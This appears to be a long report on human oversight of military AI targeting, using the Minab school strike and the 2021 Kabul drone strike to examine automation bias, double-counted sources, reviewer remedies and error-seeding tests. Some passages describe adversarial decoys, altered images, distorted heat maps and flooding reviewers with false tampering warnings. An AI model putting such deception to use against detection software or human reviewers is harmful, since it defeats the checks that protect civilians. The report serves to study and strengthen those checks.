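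Several sources blamed people from the beginning. According to Gizmodo, officials told the New York Times in March that human error had probably caused the strike and that AI was "unlikely" to have done so. Albergotti's sources blamed the thousands of people who study satellite pictures and build target lists before a war. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. Former officials told O'Connor in November that AI systems in the Iran war had largely worked as programmed.

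Albergotti published before officials involved in the inquiry described how staff had relied on Maven. By October, the Straits Times, which carries Bloomberg's reporting, listed over-reliance on AI among the causes investigators had found, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. Albergotti's account and the investigators' finding differ less than they seem to, because over-reliance is a human mistake. If Palantir never promised to detect stale data and the staff assumed that Maven would, nobody was checking for it. Omission errors can arise this way, when people take the absence of a warning as reassurance about something the program was never checking.

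Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since it can compare far more images than people can. A program might well have noticed the new walls, but noticing them was not enough to prevent the error. The analyst noticed them in 2019, and one of CNN's sources said a separate surveillance tool had also picked up the changes. Neither finding reached the database.

### Minab and deliberate deception

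The wrong label on the school at Minab came from an old entry in a human-maintained database, and none of the accounts describes an adversarial input. Iran ran the school openly, and nobody has alleged that it staged a scene, altered a picture or planted false data. As far as anyone has reported, no AI model misread an image either.

The case is relevant here because a false entry passed several human reviews. If four reviewers worked independently and each had an even chance of catching the error, all four would miss it about once in 16 times. If all four read the same entry, that chance would be closer to one in two. Nobody has published how many reviews there were or what material each reviewer used, so this calculation only illustrates why extra reviewers may add little. An opponent whose decoy got into such a database could expect the entry to remain after the decoy was gone.

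Today, too, an analyst who recognises a decoy may record it in a tool that targeting staff never open, so the false launcher stays on the target list.

Other features of the case do not carry over to deliberate deception. The second sources at Minab were reliable and easy to reach because nobody was trying to corrupt them. An opponent staging a false base would also forge its vehicle tracks, and perhaps a public listing. The case is therefore strong evidence that a service can fail to check second sources, but weak evidence about what it would find by checking a site an opponent had prepared. The case is also known only because it ended in disaster. The same reviews may have removed hundreds of wrong entries, and nobody can calculate a catch rate without that number.

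### Kabul: a fresh picture read the wrong way

On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, an American drone strike on a white Toyota killed ten civilians, seven of them children. American forces had intelligence that the Islamic State was about to attack the airport, and they had followed the car for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The people watching the video thought that his stops were a militant's errands and that the containers he loaded held explosives. Journalists later found that he had probably been carrying water.

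The Pentagon at first defended the strike, then admitted the mistake in September. In November 2021 the Air Force's inspector general reported finding no violation of law. He blamed errors in execution, poor communication, and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for existing beliefs. He also found that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch.

At Minab, reviewers approved an old record without using newer images. In Kabul, reviewers had eight hours of live video to study, and the extra time seems to have made them more confident. Every stop the car made looked like more evidence, but the video counted for little more than one source because all of it came from the same kind of camera and passed through people who already expected a car bomb.

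Independence therefore depends on how evidence is interpreted as well as how it is collected. An analyst who did not know about the suspected plot could have watched part of the video and described it. Someone could have tried to find out who owned the car or what the compound he visited was used for. Either step would have taken time, and the crews believed an attack was imminent, so it is understandable that they took neither.

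The Kabul case involved no deliberate deception, but it resembles a decoy problem more than Minab does, because the people watching had to decide what an ambiguous scene meant. A label from AI software can create the same kind of expectation as a tip about a white car. Wrong suggested ratings had this effect on the radiologists reading mammograms. If the second analyst sees the first analyst's label before looking, the second look is partly a repeat, even when the picture is new.

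### One source on several screens

A commander cannot tell from the number of data inputs Maven combines how many separate observations support the icon on the screen, and could mistake many inputs for strong corroboration.

One mistaken database entry can spread through several systems. For example, an analyst might wrongly record a site as a "naval facility." Fusion software imports the entry and places an icon on the map. Ranking software proposes the site because its type is high on the commander's list, and a language model writes a summary that mentions a naval facility. A planner then checks the no-strike list, which comes from the same database, and finds no objection. Only one person has looked at the site, even though the phrase has now appeared in five places.

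Counting repeats of one report as separate sources produces false confidence. Suppose the odds that a site is a naval facility start out even, and a report identifying it as one is four times as likely to appear if it is as if it is not. One report raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. Three independent reports raise them to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or about 98 per cent. If the second and third reports are copies of the first, the probability is still 80 per cent.

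Engineers who track aircraft with networks of sensors call this double counting. In 1997 Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a method for combining two estimates of an object's position without assuming that their errors are unrelated. It avoids overstating the combined estimate's precision, but loses some precision when the sources are independent. Such methods suit positions and speeds, but a label such as "naval facility" has no error in metres, so the reviewer may have to trace its origin by hand.

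Sensors that direct one another do not provide fully independent evidence. If radar reports a vehicle and a camera turns towards it, the camera takes a new picture, but the analyst already knows what the radar reported, and fusion software may accept a weaker match from the camera because radar has already detected something there. Combining sensors therefore protects best when someone who has not seen the other outputs reads each one.

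The press coverage of Minab has the same structure. Aydogan, the Jerusalem Post, KEYT, the Bulgarian article and The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) all repeat CNN's reporting. Both Los Angeles Times articles and the Straits Times carry Bloomberg's reporting, and The Decoder summarises one of them. The nine articles therefore rely on two newsrooms, whose unnamed sources may include the same people.

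How much weight each claim deserves depends on where it originated. Both CNN and Bloomberg reported that the civilian-harm team shrank from ten to one. Bloomberg and the New York Times each reported that an analyst had noticed the school years before. The claim that alerts were bypassed comes only from CNN's sources, and the claim that staff expected Maven to flag stale data comes only from Bloomberg's. These last two claims are the most useful for designing a review, but they have the least support.

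### What analytic standards ask about sources

American intelligence agencies write their analysis under Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, which the Director of National Intelligence reissued in 2015. Under its first standard, analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources. Relevant factors can include the age of the information, whether it is still current, and possible "denial and deception", the intelligence term for hiding real things and staging false ones. A companion directive, 206, requires agencies to cite the sources behind a published analysis so that readers can trace statements back to them.

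A source description of that kind could have exposed the problem at Minab. A file that gave the dates of the last picture and the last confirmation of the building's use would have shown everyone who approved it that both were old. But such a description helps only if its readers are willing to stop, and according to CNN, commanders went ahead even though the system warned them that the intelligence was old.

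The directive is weaker on independence. Analysts are supposed to explain how confident they are, and they may base that confidence partly on how many sources they have, but the directive includes no test for whether those sources share an origin. An analyst could cite five reports, describe each one honestly, and still miss that all five are based on one picture.

It also governs analysis by intelligence agencies, but target lists at a military command follow separate instructions. An intelligence assessment of a base may therefore include a careful note on its sources, while an icon for the same base may reach a commander without one.

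A reviewer can add the missing test without new software. For each fact the decision depends on, they write down which sensor or person observed it, when, and who interpreted the observation, then count the separate observations instead of the reports. At Minab, the count for "this building is a naval facility" would probably have been one, and that observation would have been years out of date. The count will not reveal a decoy that has fooled two sensors separately, because the observations are separate. To check for such a decoy, the reviewer has to ask how an opponent could have deceived both sensors and look for a source that the same trick would not reach.

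## Changes that help reviewers catch more errors

Analysts may fail to correct the software because they never see the wrong item, cannot tell that it is wrong, defer to the software's label, run out of time, or check the label against a source that contains the same mistake. Most trials of remedies test ways to reduce deference, probably because psychologists can produce it in an hour-long experiment with volunteers.

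Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants, including radiologists, police officers, executives and students. Eleven of the experiments concerned healthcare and five national security. They conclude that the most promising change is to get people to check for themselves, and that explaining the software's answer is often not enough. The software's mistakes were ordinary errors or ones the experimenters introduced, so the results show how people treat a wrong answer but not how well they cope with an opponent who knows the review procedure.

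### Judging before seeing the label

The simplest change is for the software to withhold its label until the analyst has recorded their own identification of the vehicle. The analyst then sees the label and may revise the answer. This makes analysts less likely to defer to the software, because an analyst who has not yet read "launcher" won't look for something that could pass for a launch tube.

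Agudo and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a defendant's guilt with help from an AI system. Participants who saw the AI's assessment before forming their own were significantly more likely to side with it when it was wrong. According to Romeo and Conti, Cabitza and colleagues (2023) tested both orders with 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists and found that seeing the AI's answer first improved the doctors' accuracy but also made its wrong answers more persuasive. Doctors who judged first tended to cling to their diagnosis if the AI disagreed, and to trust the AI too much afterwards if it agreed. An intelligence service that hides the AI's label until analysts have made their own judgment may therefore lose some accuracy when the AI is working normally, but be better protected when adversarial inputs fool it.

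The order in which people see the problem and the AI's suggestion also matters less when they are rushed. Cao and colleagues (2023) gave 40 people limited time to look at a problem before the AI's suggestion appeared, and limited time to decide afterwards. Less time to decide made people rely more on the suggestion, while a longer first look encouraged them to trust their own judgement. The effect varied by task, and people resisted the AI more on spatial reasoning than on estimating a count. If an analyst has 20 seconds per item, hiding the AI's label for the first 10 will probably help little.

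The software's label is also hard to hide in a detection queue. If the software sends reviewers only suspected launchers, they know it labeled every picture "launcher". A service could mix in vehicles that the software had not flagged, taken from the random checks described earlier, and ask the analyst to name each vehicle without seeing a label. This requires extra readings, but those readings also serve as the check for launchers hidden from the software.

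### A second reader who works without the machine

A second analyst can examine the same picture without seeing the software's box, label or score, or the first analyst's opinion. This makes the second analyst less likely to defer to either, and it can also recover objects the software never flagged, provided that the second analyst gets the whole picture instead of the flagged part. In five experiments by Matzen and colleagues (2024), people looking for objects with the help of detection software had more difficulty noticing a target the software had missed than rejecting a false alarm. An unmarked picture at least has no box to draw the analyst's attention away from a missed target.

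The largest body of evidence comes from breast screening. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2018), in *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening*, analysed a year of records from English centres, covering about 805,000 women. The centres found 7,055 cancers, including 627 (about 9 per cent) that only the second reader had spotted. That is one additional cancer for about every 1,280 second readings.

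A second reader also raises more false alarms. The first readers alone would have recalled 4.8 per cent of the women for further tests, and the two readers together would have recalled 6.2 per cent. The centres sent disagreements to other readers for arbitration, which brought the rate down to 4.1 per cent. So the full procedure found more cancers than one reader and recalled fewer women. The figures come from routine records, not a randomised trial. They may understate what a fully independent reader adds, because some English centres let the second reader see the first reader's decision.

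Researchers have more recently tested whether software can replace one of the two readers. In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023), two radiologists and an AI program read the mammograms of 55,581 women. One radiologist plus the program found 261 cancers, two radiologists found 250, and all three readers together found 269. The second radiologist added only eight cancers, or 3 per cent, to those found by one radiologist and the program.

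Nobody was trying to fool the Swedish program, so its figures are weak grounds for dropping the second human reader in intelligence analysis. If an opponent makes the software miss one type of launcher, a service with only one human reader depends on that person's judgement for those items, and that person has the software's output on the screen. A second reader will seem to add little while the software works, so a service that wants this protection has to keep paying for one during those periods.

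Arbitration also offers a way to save time. Take the earlier figures for 1,000 detections, with software that is right 98 per cent of the time, an analyst who judges without the label and is right 84 per cent of the time, and errors that are unrelated. The two disagree on

1,000 × (0.98 × 0.16 + 0.02 × 0.84) ≈ 174 items.

Those 174 include about 17 of the software's 20 errors. Having a third person spend 20 minutes on each disagreement takes 58 hours, compared with 333 hours to do the same for every item. The saving depends on the assumption that the errors are unrelated. A good decoy misleads both the analyst and the software, so they agree and the item skips arbitration. The extra time therefore goes to errors that mislead only the software.

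### Prompts that make the reviewer check

Before the software accepts the label "launcher", it could require the analyst to count the axles, mark the launch tube on the picture, and say whether tracks lead to the vehicle. Psychologists call this kind of step cognitive forcing because it interrupts a quick decision and pushes the person to think it through.

In the main experiment in Romeo and Conti's review, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) asked 199 people to choose substitutes for ingredients in meals, with an AI program recommending answers. Some participants saw a recommendation with an explanation or a statement of uncertainty. Others had to ask for the recommendation, wait for it, or commit to their own choice first. When the AI was right, the two groups performed similarly. When it was wrong, people who had faced one of these obstacles followed its advice significantly less often.

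The participants disliked the obstacles and tended to give lower ratings to the designs they performed better with. An intelligence service that chose a screen based on its analysts' preferences would therefore probably choose one that helps them less. The obstacles also helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than people who don't, so they may be least useful to the reviewers who most need them.

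Buçinca and colleagues tested delays rather than questions about particular features, and swapping ingredients is very different from identifying vehicles. A study by Kupfer and colleagues (2023) is closer to the idea of making people look at parts. They had 93 people choose between job candidates with an AI dashboard. Some saw a single matching score, and others saw separate scores for education, skills and personality. Participants who checked more thoroughly made more accurate decisions, and those with a single score checked less. Yet the single score did not make decisions measurably worse. People who check thoroughly may already be better at the task, in which case making others follow the same steps would not help them as much.

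Prompts to check evidence help only some of the reviewers who defer to software. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an article on the ethics of the subject, distinguishes people who follow a machine without checking readily available evidence from people who follow it despite knowing of contrary evidence. If software labels a vehicle as a launcher that has four axles, a prompt to count the axles helps an analyst who wouldn't have counted, but not one who counts three, knows the launcher has four, and accepts the label because the software is usually right. That analyst needs a rule that sends the item to someone else when the count doesn't match the label.

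If the questions take one minute per item, 1,000 items take about 17 hours. Analysts may also start answering from habit, entering "four axles" because the last 50 vehicles had four, and the published experiments are too short to show how quickly this happens. A decoy builder who gets hold of a fixed list of questions would also know which features to copy. Changing the questions from time to time and asking them only about items headed for a target list would limit these problems.

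### Explanations and heat maps

Engineers often propose that the software should show the reasons for its answers. Some tools draw the explanation maps described earlier, also called heat maps, while others list factors or describe what would have changed the result. Engineers hope that a reviewer who sees a bad reason will reject the answer, but the results of trials have mostly been disappointing.

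Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) tested heat maps with 92 radiologists reading mammograms. The maps improved accuracy only when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the maps tended to encourage over-diagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the coloured areas and neglected the rest. Naiseh and colleagues (2023) gave four kinds of explanation to 41 people screening chemotherapy prescriptions, and none significantly improved their ability to spot a wrong recommendation. Jacobs and colleagues (2021) studied antidepressant prescribing and found that overly simple explanations made wrong advice especially misleading, while Cecil and colleagues (2024) found that complex explanations were hard to process.

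Vered, Livni and colleagues, in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, tested explanations in a game and in a mock radiology exercise. The explanations did not reduce overreliance on the AI and sometimes increased it. People worked faster with them, and their answers were often more accurate, so a manager measuring speed and average accuracy would judge the explanations a success. Romeo and Conti report the researchers' view that people may take an explanation as a sign that the AI deserves trust, instead of using it to criticise the answer as intended.

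Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had 731 people solve mazes with AI help, and argue that explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make checking the AI's answer easier than doing the task alone. For example, a person who needs minutes to solve a hard maze can check a suggested route in seconds.

An analyst can compare a measured length of 12 metres, shown beside a scale bar, with the known length of the launcher, or compare an earlier picture of the same spot with the new one. A heat map over a vehicle's rear half doesn't allow this kind of check, because it shows where the evidence lay but not whether the evidence supports the label. Nobody appears to have tested whether the measurement or the earlier picture helps analysts catch more errors, but both meet the condition that Vasconcelos and colleagues identified, and the heat map does not.

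An opponent can also distort the explanations, as McCoppin and colleagues warned, so a reassuring heat map is not independent evidence that an image is sound.

### Warnings that an input looks altered

A second program can look for signs of tampering and warn the reviewer, which helps analysts who could not detect the alteration themselves. A patch detector like Van Etten's could also bring them an item they would otherwise never have seen. Tests of such detectors have involved only software, and no published trial appears to show whether they help intelligence analysts catch more errors.

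When few pictures are altered, most of a detector's warnings can be false. Suppose that two of 1,000 pictures are altered, and that the detector flags 90 per cent of altered pictures and 5 per cent of clean ones. It produces about 52 warnings, of which about 50 are false, so roughly one in 29 is right. Finding every altered picture would only raise this to one in 26, whereas cutting the false alarm rate from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent would raise it to about one in four. A service choosing between detectors should therefore look first at how often they raise false alarms on its own clean pictures, which vendors' accuracy figures may not show.

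People learn to dismiss warnings that are usually wrong. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 per cent of the alerts in the studies they reviewed. Many of these decisions were sound because the alerts were irrelevant, but the habit of clicking past alerts also leads clinicians to dismiss the few that matter.

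People can ignore even accurate warnings. CSET describes the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, in which the driver had been watching a film and had ignored repeated alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million vehicles and made the alerts more prominent through a software update. It also had the system suspend drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The American road safety regulator opened an investigation into that update four months later. Commanders reportedly bypassed alerts about old intelligence in much the same way before the Minab strike, though they were working to a deadline.

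Once a warning system exists, an analyst may also take the lack of a warning as proof that a picture is authentic, although the detector may recognize only the kinds of tampering in its training data. This problem may get worse in war. Sato and colleagues (2020) had 40 people monitor a task with a warning system that was 70 per cent reliable. Those who believed the risk was high trusted the system more, regardless of its actual reliability.

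An opponent can also overload reviewers with warnings by putting conspicuous patches on 100 worthless lorries. In the example above, warnings would rise from 52 to about 142 a day, and checking them at 20 minutes each would take 47 hours instead of 17. Sending warnings to a small specialist team would be better than showing them to every reviewer because it protects the other reviewers' attention, although the specialists would still have to handle the extra warnings.

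### Training on altered examples and on the model's failures

Training with altered images should help analysts who cannot see tampering, but the direct evidence is weak. In a study by Zhou and colleagues, half an hour of training with forged mammograms clearly improved only one of the five readers. A longer course with explained examples might work better, but nobody appears to have tried one with intelligence analysts.

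Teaching people how the model fails has somewhat better support. In Kupfer and colleagues' experiment on job candidates, participants who were told about possible AI errors checked more intensively. Reminding them of their responsibility had no significant effect, and Romeo and Conti note that an earlier review also found accountability alone ineffective. This counts against a common argument for human review, that analysts will check carefully because they are personally accountable for the result. They may well want to check carefully, but the reminder did not make checking any easier.

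The order of lessons also matters. Nourani and colleagues (2022) showed people either an AI system's strengths or its weaknesses first. Those who saw the strengths first relied on the system more and made more errors, while those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated it. Explanations did not undo either impression. Instructors would do well to show the failures early, then enough correct answers that analysts don't start rejecting real launchers.

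Knowledge of the subject seems to protect people from AI errors better than a general warning about AI does. Kücking and colleagues (2024) tested 210 nurses and doctors on wound assessment, and those with training in wound care were less likely to accept the software's wrong advice. Dikmen and Burns (2022) gave students background on lending before they assessed loans with AI help, and the students relied less on its incorrect predictions. For an imagery analyst, the equivalent is skill at identifying launchers, which takes years to develop and may erode with heavy use of detection software.

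A short course on AI could do harm if it leaves people overconfident, as the nine-country aircraft experiment suggests. The West Point cadets' lower error rate is more encouraging, although their training may not explain it. Scepticism is not enough either, since Gaube and colleagues (2021) found that radiologists rated AI advice as lower in quality but relied on it anyway.

CSET recommends that organisations set and maintain qualification standards for users' understanding of a system, and gives Tesla as an example of what happens without them. Tesla's updates changed how its cars behaved, but drivers received no training or certification, just a text summary they could skip. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, had better access to information about the system than almost any driver, yet he wrote after testing Autopilot in 2016 that he had driven past his exits because he was absorbed in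 emails and calls.

Analysts need new training with every important update to a detection model, because the new version will fail in different places. Duan and colleagues (2024) studied 45 people working with an AI agent on reconnaissance photographs and found that people carry trust from one AI system to the next, which they seldom do with human colleagues. Analysts who have worked for a year with a good detector may therefore start by trusting its successor more than its record justifies. The training should ideally include examples of what the new model gets wrong, though it takes time away from review.

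### Software that re-checks people's conclusions

Human reviewers usually check the AI, but after the strike on the school in Minab, Palantir developed tools that search the original intelligence for inconsistencies and gaps that human reviewers missed, according to Fakti.bg's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175*, which relays Bloomberg. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told CBS News that this AI "double checks more of the work outside the process that we own". *PLTR Stock At Record High*, Asianet Newsable's report on the interview, adds that he called the Bloomberg reporting wrong and considered human error the likely cause of the strike.

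The tools address the problem of several reviewers relying on one bad source. Before the strike, according to Albergotti, computers normally compared old and new pictures only if a human reviewer noticed something odd and asked for a comparison. Software that compared the pictures for every target could have found the changes to the Minab site without a reviewer first suspecting a problem.

Whether it would have worked depends on what the software can read. A program that checks a file only against the outdated military database would find the Minab entry consistent. To catch the error, it would need new imagery, public listings, or the separate tool in which an analyst had noted the changes in 2019. An opponent can corrupt some of those sources, for example by editing a business listing so that a missile depot appears to be a school, which could make the software flag a correct target as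 doubtful.

Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon appears to have published how many stale entries the tools find, how many they miss, or how many valid targets they wrongly flag. The only public evidence that the tools work comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources and an executive whose company sells the system. Their accounts are good evidence that Palantir built the tools, but almost no evidence that the tools catch errors.

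Reviewers could also come to defer to re-checking software. Staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale information, and they would have more reason to expect this of a tool designed to do it. Reviewers may then stop looking for old data altogether. It is safer for them to finish their own check of the dates and sources before they see the software's findings, just as it is safer to assess a picture before seeing its label.

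Sankar said that work which used to take 50 people two weeks now takes one person four hours. If that is accurate, and assuming 40-hour weeks, about 4,000 hours of labour have been reduced to four. Putting even a tenth of the saving into checking would give reviewers some 400 hours, but he didn't say where the time has gone. The remedies with the best evidence all require more reviewer time, and a service that doesn't have enough to apply them to every item can reserve them for the items closest to a strike.

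| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Main cost or risk | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording a judgement before seeing the label | Deferred | Longer reviews, and perhaps less accuracy on ordinary days | Moderate: several experiments with mixed results, including some with doctors |
| Second reader without the machine's output | Deferred; never saw the item, if the reader searches the whole picture | A second person's labour, plus arbitration | Strong in breast screening, untested on intelligence analysts |
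| Prompts to check specific features | Deferred | Time, annoyance and answers given from habit | Limited: one good experiment on delays, none on vehicle features |
| Explanations and heat maps | Had no time, since people often finish sooner | Can make wrong advice more convincing | Fairly strong that they do not reliably reduce deference |
| Tampering warnings | Could not perceive it; sometimes never saw the item | False alarms, and false comfort when there is no warning | Weak: tests of software without analysts |
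| Training on altered examples | Could not perceive it | Staff time, and more suspicion of genuine pictures | Weak: one small study with little benefit |
| Training on how the model fails | Deferred | Staff time, repeated after each update | Moderate for encouraging checks, weak for catching errors |
| Software that re-checks human conclusions | Shared a bad source | Staff may stop checking dates themselves | Very weak: unnamed sources and the seller's own claims |

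## Measuring how many errors the review catches

Officer cadets and radiologists differed so widely in how often they resisted wrong answers that a service cannot use their results to predict how its own analysts will do. The service has to test its analysts on its own review queue, using errors whose correct answers it already knows. Airports have tested security staff in a similar way for about two decades.

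### Threat images in airport scanners

Officers who X-ray luggage almost never see a real bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a pre-recorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scan of a passenger's bag. The software records whether the officer reports the threat, and the officer gets regular feedback. Many countries require the method by law. At many European airports, officers whose hit rate falls below a minimum must take further training and pass a test before they screen bags again.

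*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that officers at one European airport detected an average of 88 per cent of projected threats. Earlier studies had found rates of about 80 to 90 per cent. The researchers then asked 51 of the airport's professional screeners to rate the realism of 600 images sampled from its machines.

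The screeners considered 34 per cent of the images unrealistic. In 24 per cent, the threat was in an odd position, such as passing through the heel of a shoe or floating at an angle beside neatly packed belongings. In 26 per cent, the scene was implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Some images had both faults. Most of the faults were in images where the threat had been added to a tray of loose items. Of these images, 65 per cent had at least one fault, compared with 8 per cent when the threat was inside a bag.

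An officer can catch a badly made image by spotting its flaws, so Riz à Porta and colleagues expect the hit rate to overstate how often officers would find real threats. Officers may not have noticed every flaw, though, since few of them have ever seen a real bomb in a scan. The researchers consider the hit rate more useful for comparing officers, because those who do well on projected threats also do well on a separate certification test.

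The method tests whether an officer notices a threat, but not whether the officer would overrule software that has labelled the bag harmless. It also makes threats more common, which helps people find them. The 88 per cent figure therefore applies to officers who regularly see projected threats, and it would probably fall if the airport stopped projecting them. If an intelligence service seeded errors for a month, got a good result and then stopped, that result would no longer apply.

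### Seeding errors in a review queue

The service first chooses which errors to plant. Each type tests a different part of the review, so a good mix includes both errors that careful reviewers should catch and errors they would probably miss.

| Seeded error | What the reviewer receives | Check that should catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label on a clear picture | A lorry labelled "launcher" | The analyst's first look |
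| Decoy | A genuine photograph of a plywood launcher | Independent evidence |
| Forged picture | An altered copy of a real image | Comparison with a trusted earlier picture |
| Mistranslated call | A fluent passage with the wrong meaning | A linguist who plays the recording |
| Outdated record | A site whose use has changed | The dates and sources in the file |
| Induced miss | Nothing, because the software raised no alert | A random check of unflagged material |

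The best seeds are the software's past mistakes that someone later caught, and photographs the service has taken of its own decoys and patterned vehicles. Pasting a launcher into an old picture is easier but risks the flaws that screeners noticed at the airport. Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest preparing complete images in advance and checking their quality. A service could ask analysts outside the test to pick the seeds out of a mixed batch, then discard any they identify. It should also insert ordinary items with verified answers in the same way, so that traces of the insertion don't reveal which items are errors.

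The service should then add seeds to the queue at a realistic rate. Suppose reviewers handle 1,000 detections a day and 20 are already wrong. Ten seeds a day would raise the share of errors from 2 per cent to about 3. Planting 200 in one day would finish the test sooner, but more than one item in six would be wrong, and reviewers would soon start looking for errors. The service should spread the seeds over every shift, including its last hour. Reviewers can know that the service seeds errors, as long as they don't know which items are seeds or when to expect them.

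A seeded launcher must never reach a real target list. A small team outside the review should keep the list of seeds, and the software should withdraw each one as soon as the analyst has decided. Because of this withdrawal, the test covers only the analyst's initial review. To test vetting and legal review, the service needs a separate exercise in which staff work through copies of target files that contain known errors.

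Induced misses never enter the queue, so measuring them needs a different method. The test team can put a picture of a launcher into the incoming imagery and suppress the software's alert. In the earlier example, analysts checked 500 of 9,841 unflagged vehicles a day, so each hidden launcher has about a 5 per cent chance of being checked. Of 20 hidden launchers, they would expect to find one. If the same analysts caught 45 of 60 planted images in the queue, their overall catch rate would be 46 out of 80, or 57.5 per cent, instead of 75 per cent. The service should report results for the queue and for unflagged material separately, because they need different remedies.

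For every item, the service should record the decision, the time it took and whether the analyst opened another source. Rejecting a false label counts as a catch even if the analyst didn't notice any tampering, so reports of tampering need a separate count. The service can count false alarms using the verified ordinary items. It must also decide beforehand how to score "unsure". That answer can fairly count as a catch if the item then goes to someone with time to investigate, but not if the item continues to the target list.

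Finally, the service should compare the reviewers' results with those of the software alone and those of analysts who cannot see its labels. All three should be tested on the same items, with different analysts in each test so that nobody recognises a picture from the other test. The table gives invented results for 1,000 detections, 20 of them wrong, in which analysts without the labels are right 84 per cent of the time.

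| Who decides | Errors caught, of 20 | Correct detections rejected, of 980 | Right decisions, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0 | 0 | 980 |
| Analyst without the software's label | 17 | 157 | 840 |
| Analyst with the software's label | 15 | 10 | 985 |

The analyst who sees the label makes the most correct decisions, but the analyst who doesn't see it catches two more errors. Deference to the software could explain this, although a gap of two might also be chance. The software alone scores only half a point less than the analyst who sees the label, so overall accuracy would barely distinguish a careful reviewer from one who accepts everything.

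### How many seeded errors are enough

Suppose reviewers catch 45 of 60 seeded errors, or 75 per cent. Another 60 seeds would probably give a slightly different result, so the service needs a range. The usual approximation for a 95 per cent interval is

0.75 ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 60) ≈ 0.75 ± 0.11

or 64 to 86 per cent. A more accurate formula, which the American statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, gives 63 to 84 per cent. If the service repeated the whole test many times, about 95 per cent of such intervals would contain the true catch rate. At the bottom of this range, 37 of every 100 errors get through, and at the top 16 do, so the test leaves a great deal undecided.

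To narrow the interval to about 5 points either side, the service would need

1.96² × 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 288 seeds

which would take 29 days at ten seeds a day.

Even if reviewers catch all 60 seeded errors, their true miss rate could still be about 5 per cent. At that rate, the chance of catching all 60 is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6 per cent, so a perfect score makes a much higher miss rate unlikely. As a rule of thumb, when reviewers miss none of *n* seeds, the miss rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. To show that it is below 1 per cent, the service would need about 300 seeds with no misses.

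The total can also hide a serious weakness. The 45 catches might consist of all 20 mislabelled lorries, all 20 forged pictures and only five of the 20 decoys. The interval for decoys alone would run from 11 to 47 per cent, and an opponent who knew about the weakness would use decoys. Results for each type of error therefore matter more than the average, and a service with few seeds should use most of them on the types it most expects to face.

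These calculations assume that each seed is a separate test, but several seeds reviewed by one person are partly a test of that person. Suppose ten analysts see six seeds each, and the correlation between one analyst's results is 0.2. The 60 seeds then provide only as much information as

60 / (1 + 5 × 0.2) = 30

independent ones, and the interval widens to 57 to 87 per cent. Using more analysts with fewer seeds each would help. Scores for individuals are shakier still. An analyst who catches 75 per cent of errors in the long run will catch 12 or fewer out of 20 about one time in ten, so a service that copied the airports' minimum score would send some good analysts for retraining because of bad luck.

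Testing a remedy takes many more seeds. Suppose the service wants to know whether hiding the software's label raises the catch rate from 75 to 85 per cent. For a four-in-five chance of detecting that improvement, it needs about 250 seeds with the label hidden and 250 with it visible, which takes 50 days at ten seeds a day. The service could use the same method to compare catch rates for a 20-second check and a 20-minute one.

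Seeds can also help estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 75 per cent of seeds and find 30 real errors in the same period, there were probably about 30 / 0.75 = 40 real errors, of which they missed ten. With the interval of 63 to 84 per cent, they could have missed roughly 6 to 18. The estimate holds only if real errors are as easy to catch as seeded ones. That assumption fails if an opponent uses a deception the test team never imagined, and adding more seeds will not reveal the failure.

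### What official tests have measured

The Government Accountability Office report of 14 October 2026 on responsible AI at the Pentagon is the most recent public audit of how the department oversees these tools. Six of the ten officials who answered the audit's survey said their teams had identified risks in using their projects in operations, KJZZ reported. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* notes that the auditors selected the ten projects, so the proportions may not apply to the more than 300 others.

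The auditors also found that too few people were available to follow up on such problems. By February 2026, the Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to Military Times. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete. A working council that could have helped projects share solutions did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the staffing shortage, but had done neither by 22 October. Officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies.

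These findings concern procedures and staffing. The survey relied on what officials said about their projects, and the results in the press accounts don't include a catch rate. Most projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the Pentagon's guidelines, but a project can do that without testing its reviewers.

The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation, or DOT&E, checks whether equipment works when ordinary troops use it in realistic conditions. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers dozens of programmes but has no chapter on Maven. The office also completed a report for the Senate Armed Services Committee on testing the survivability of AI systems. That report may be more relevant, but the annual report's summary lists it without giving its findings. Classified tests of Maven may also exist.

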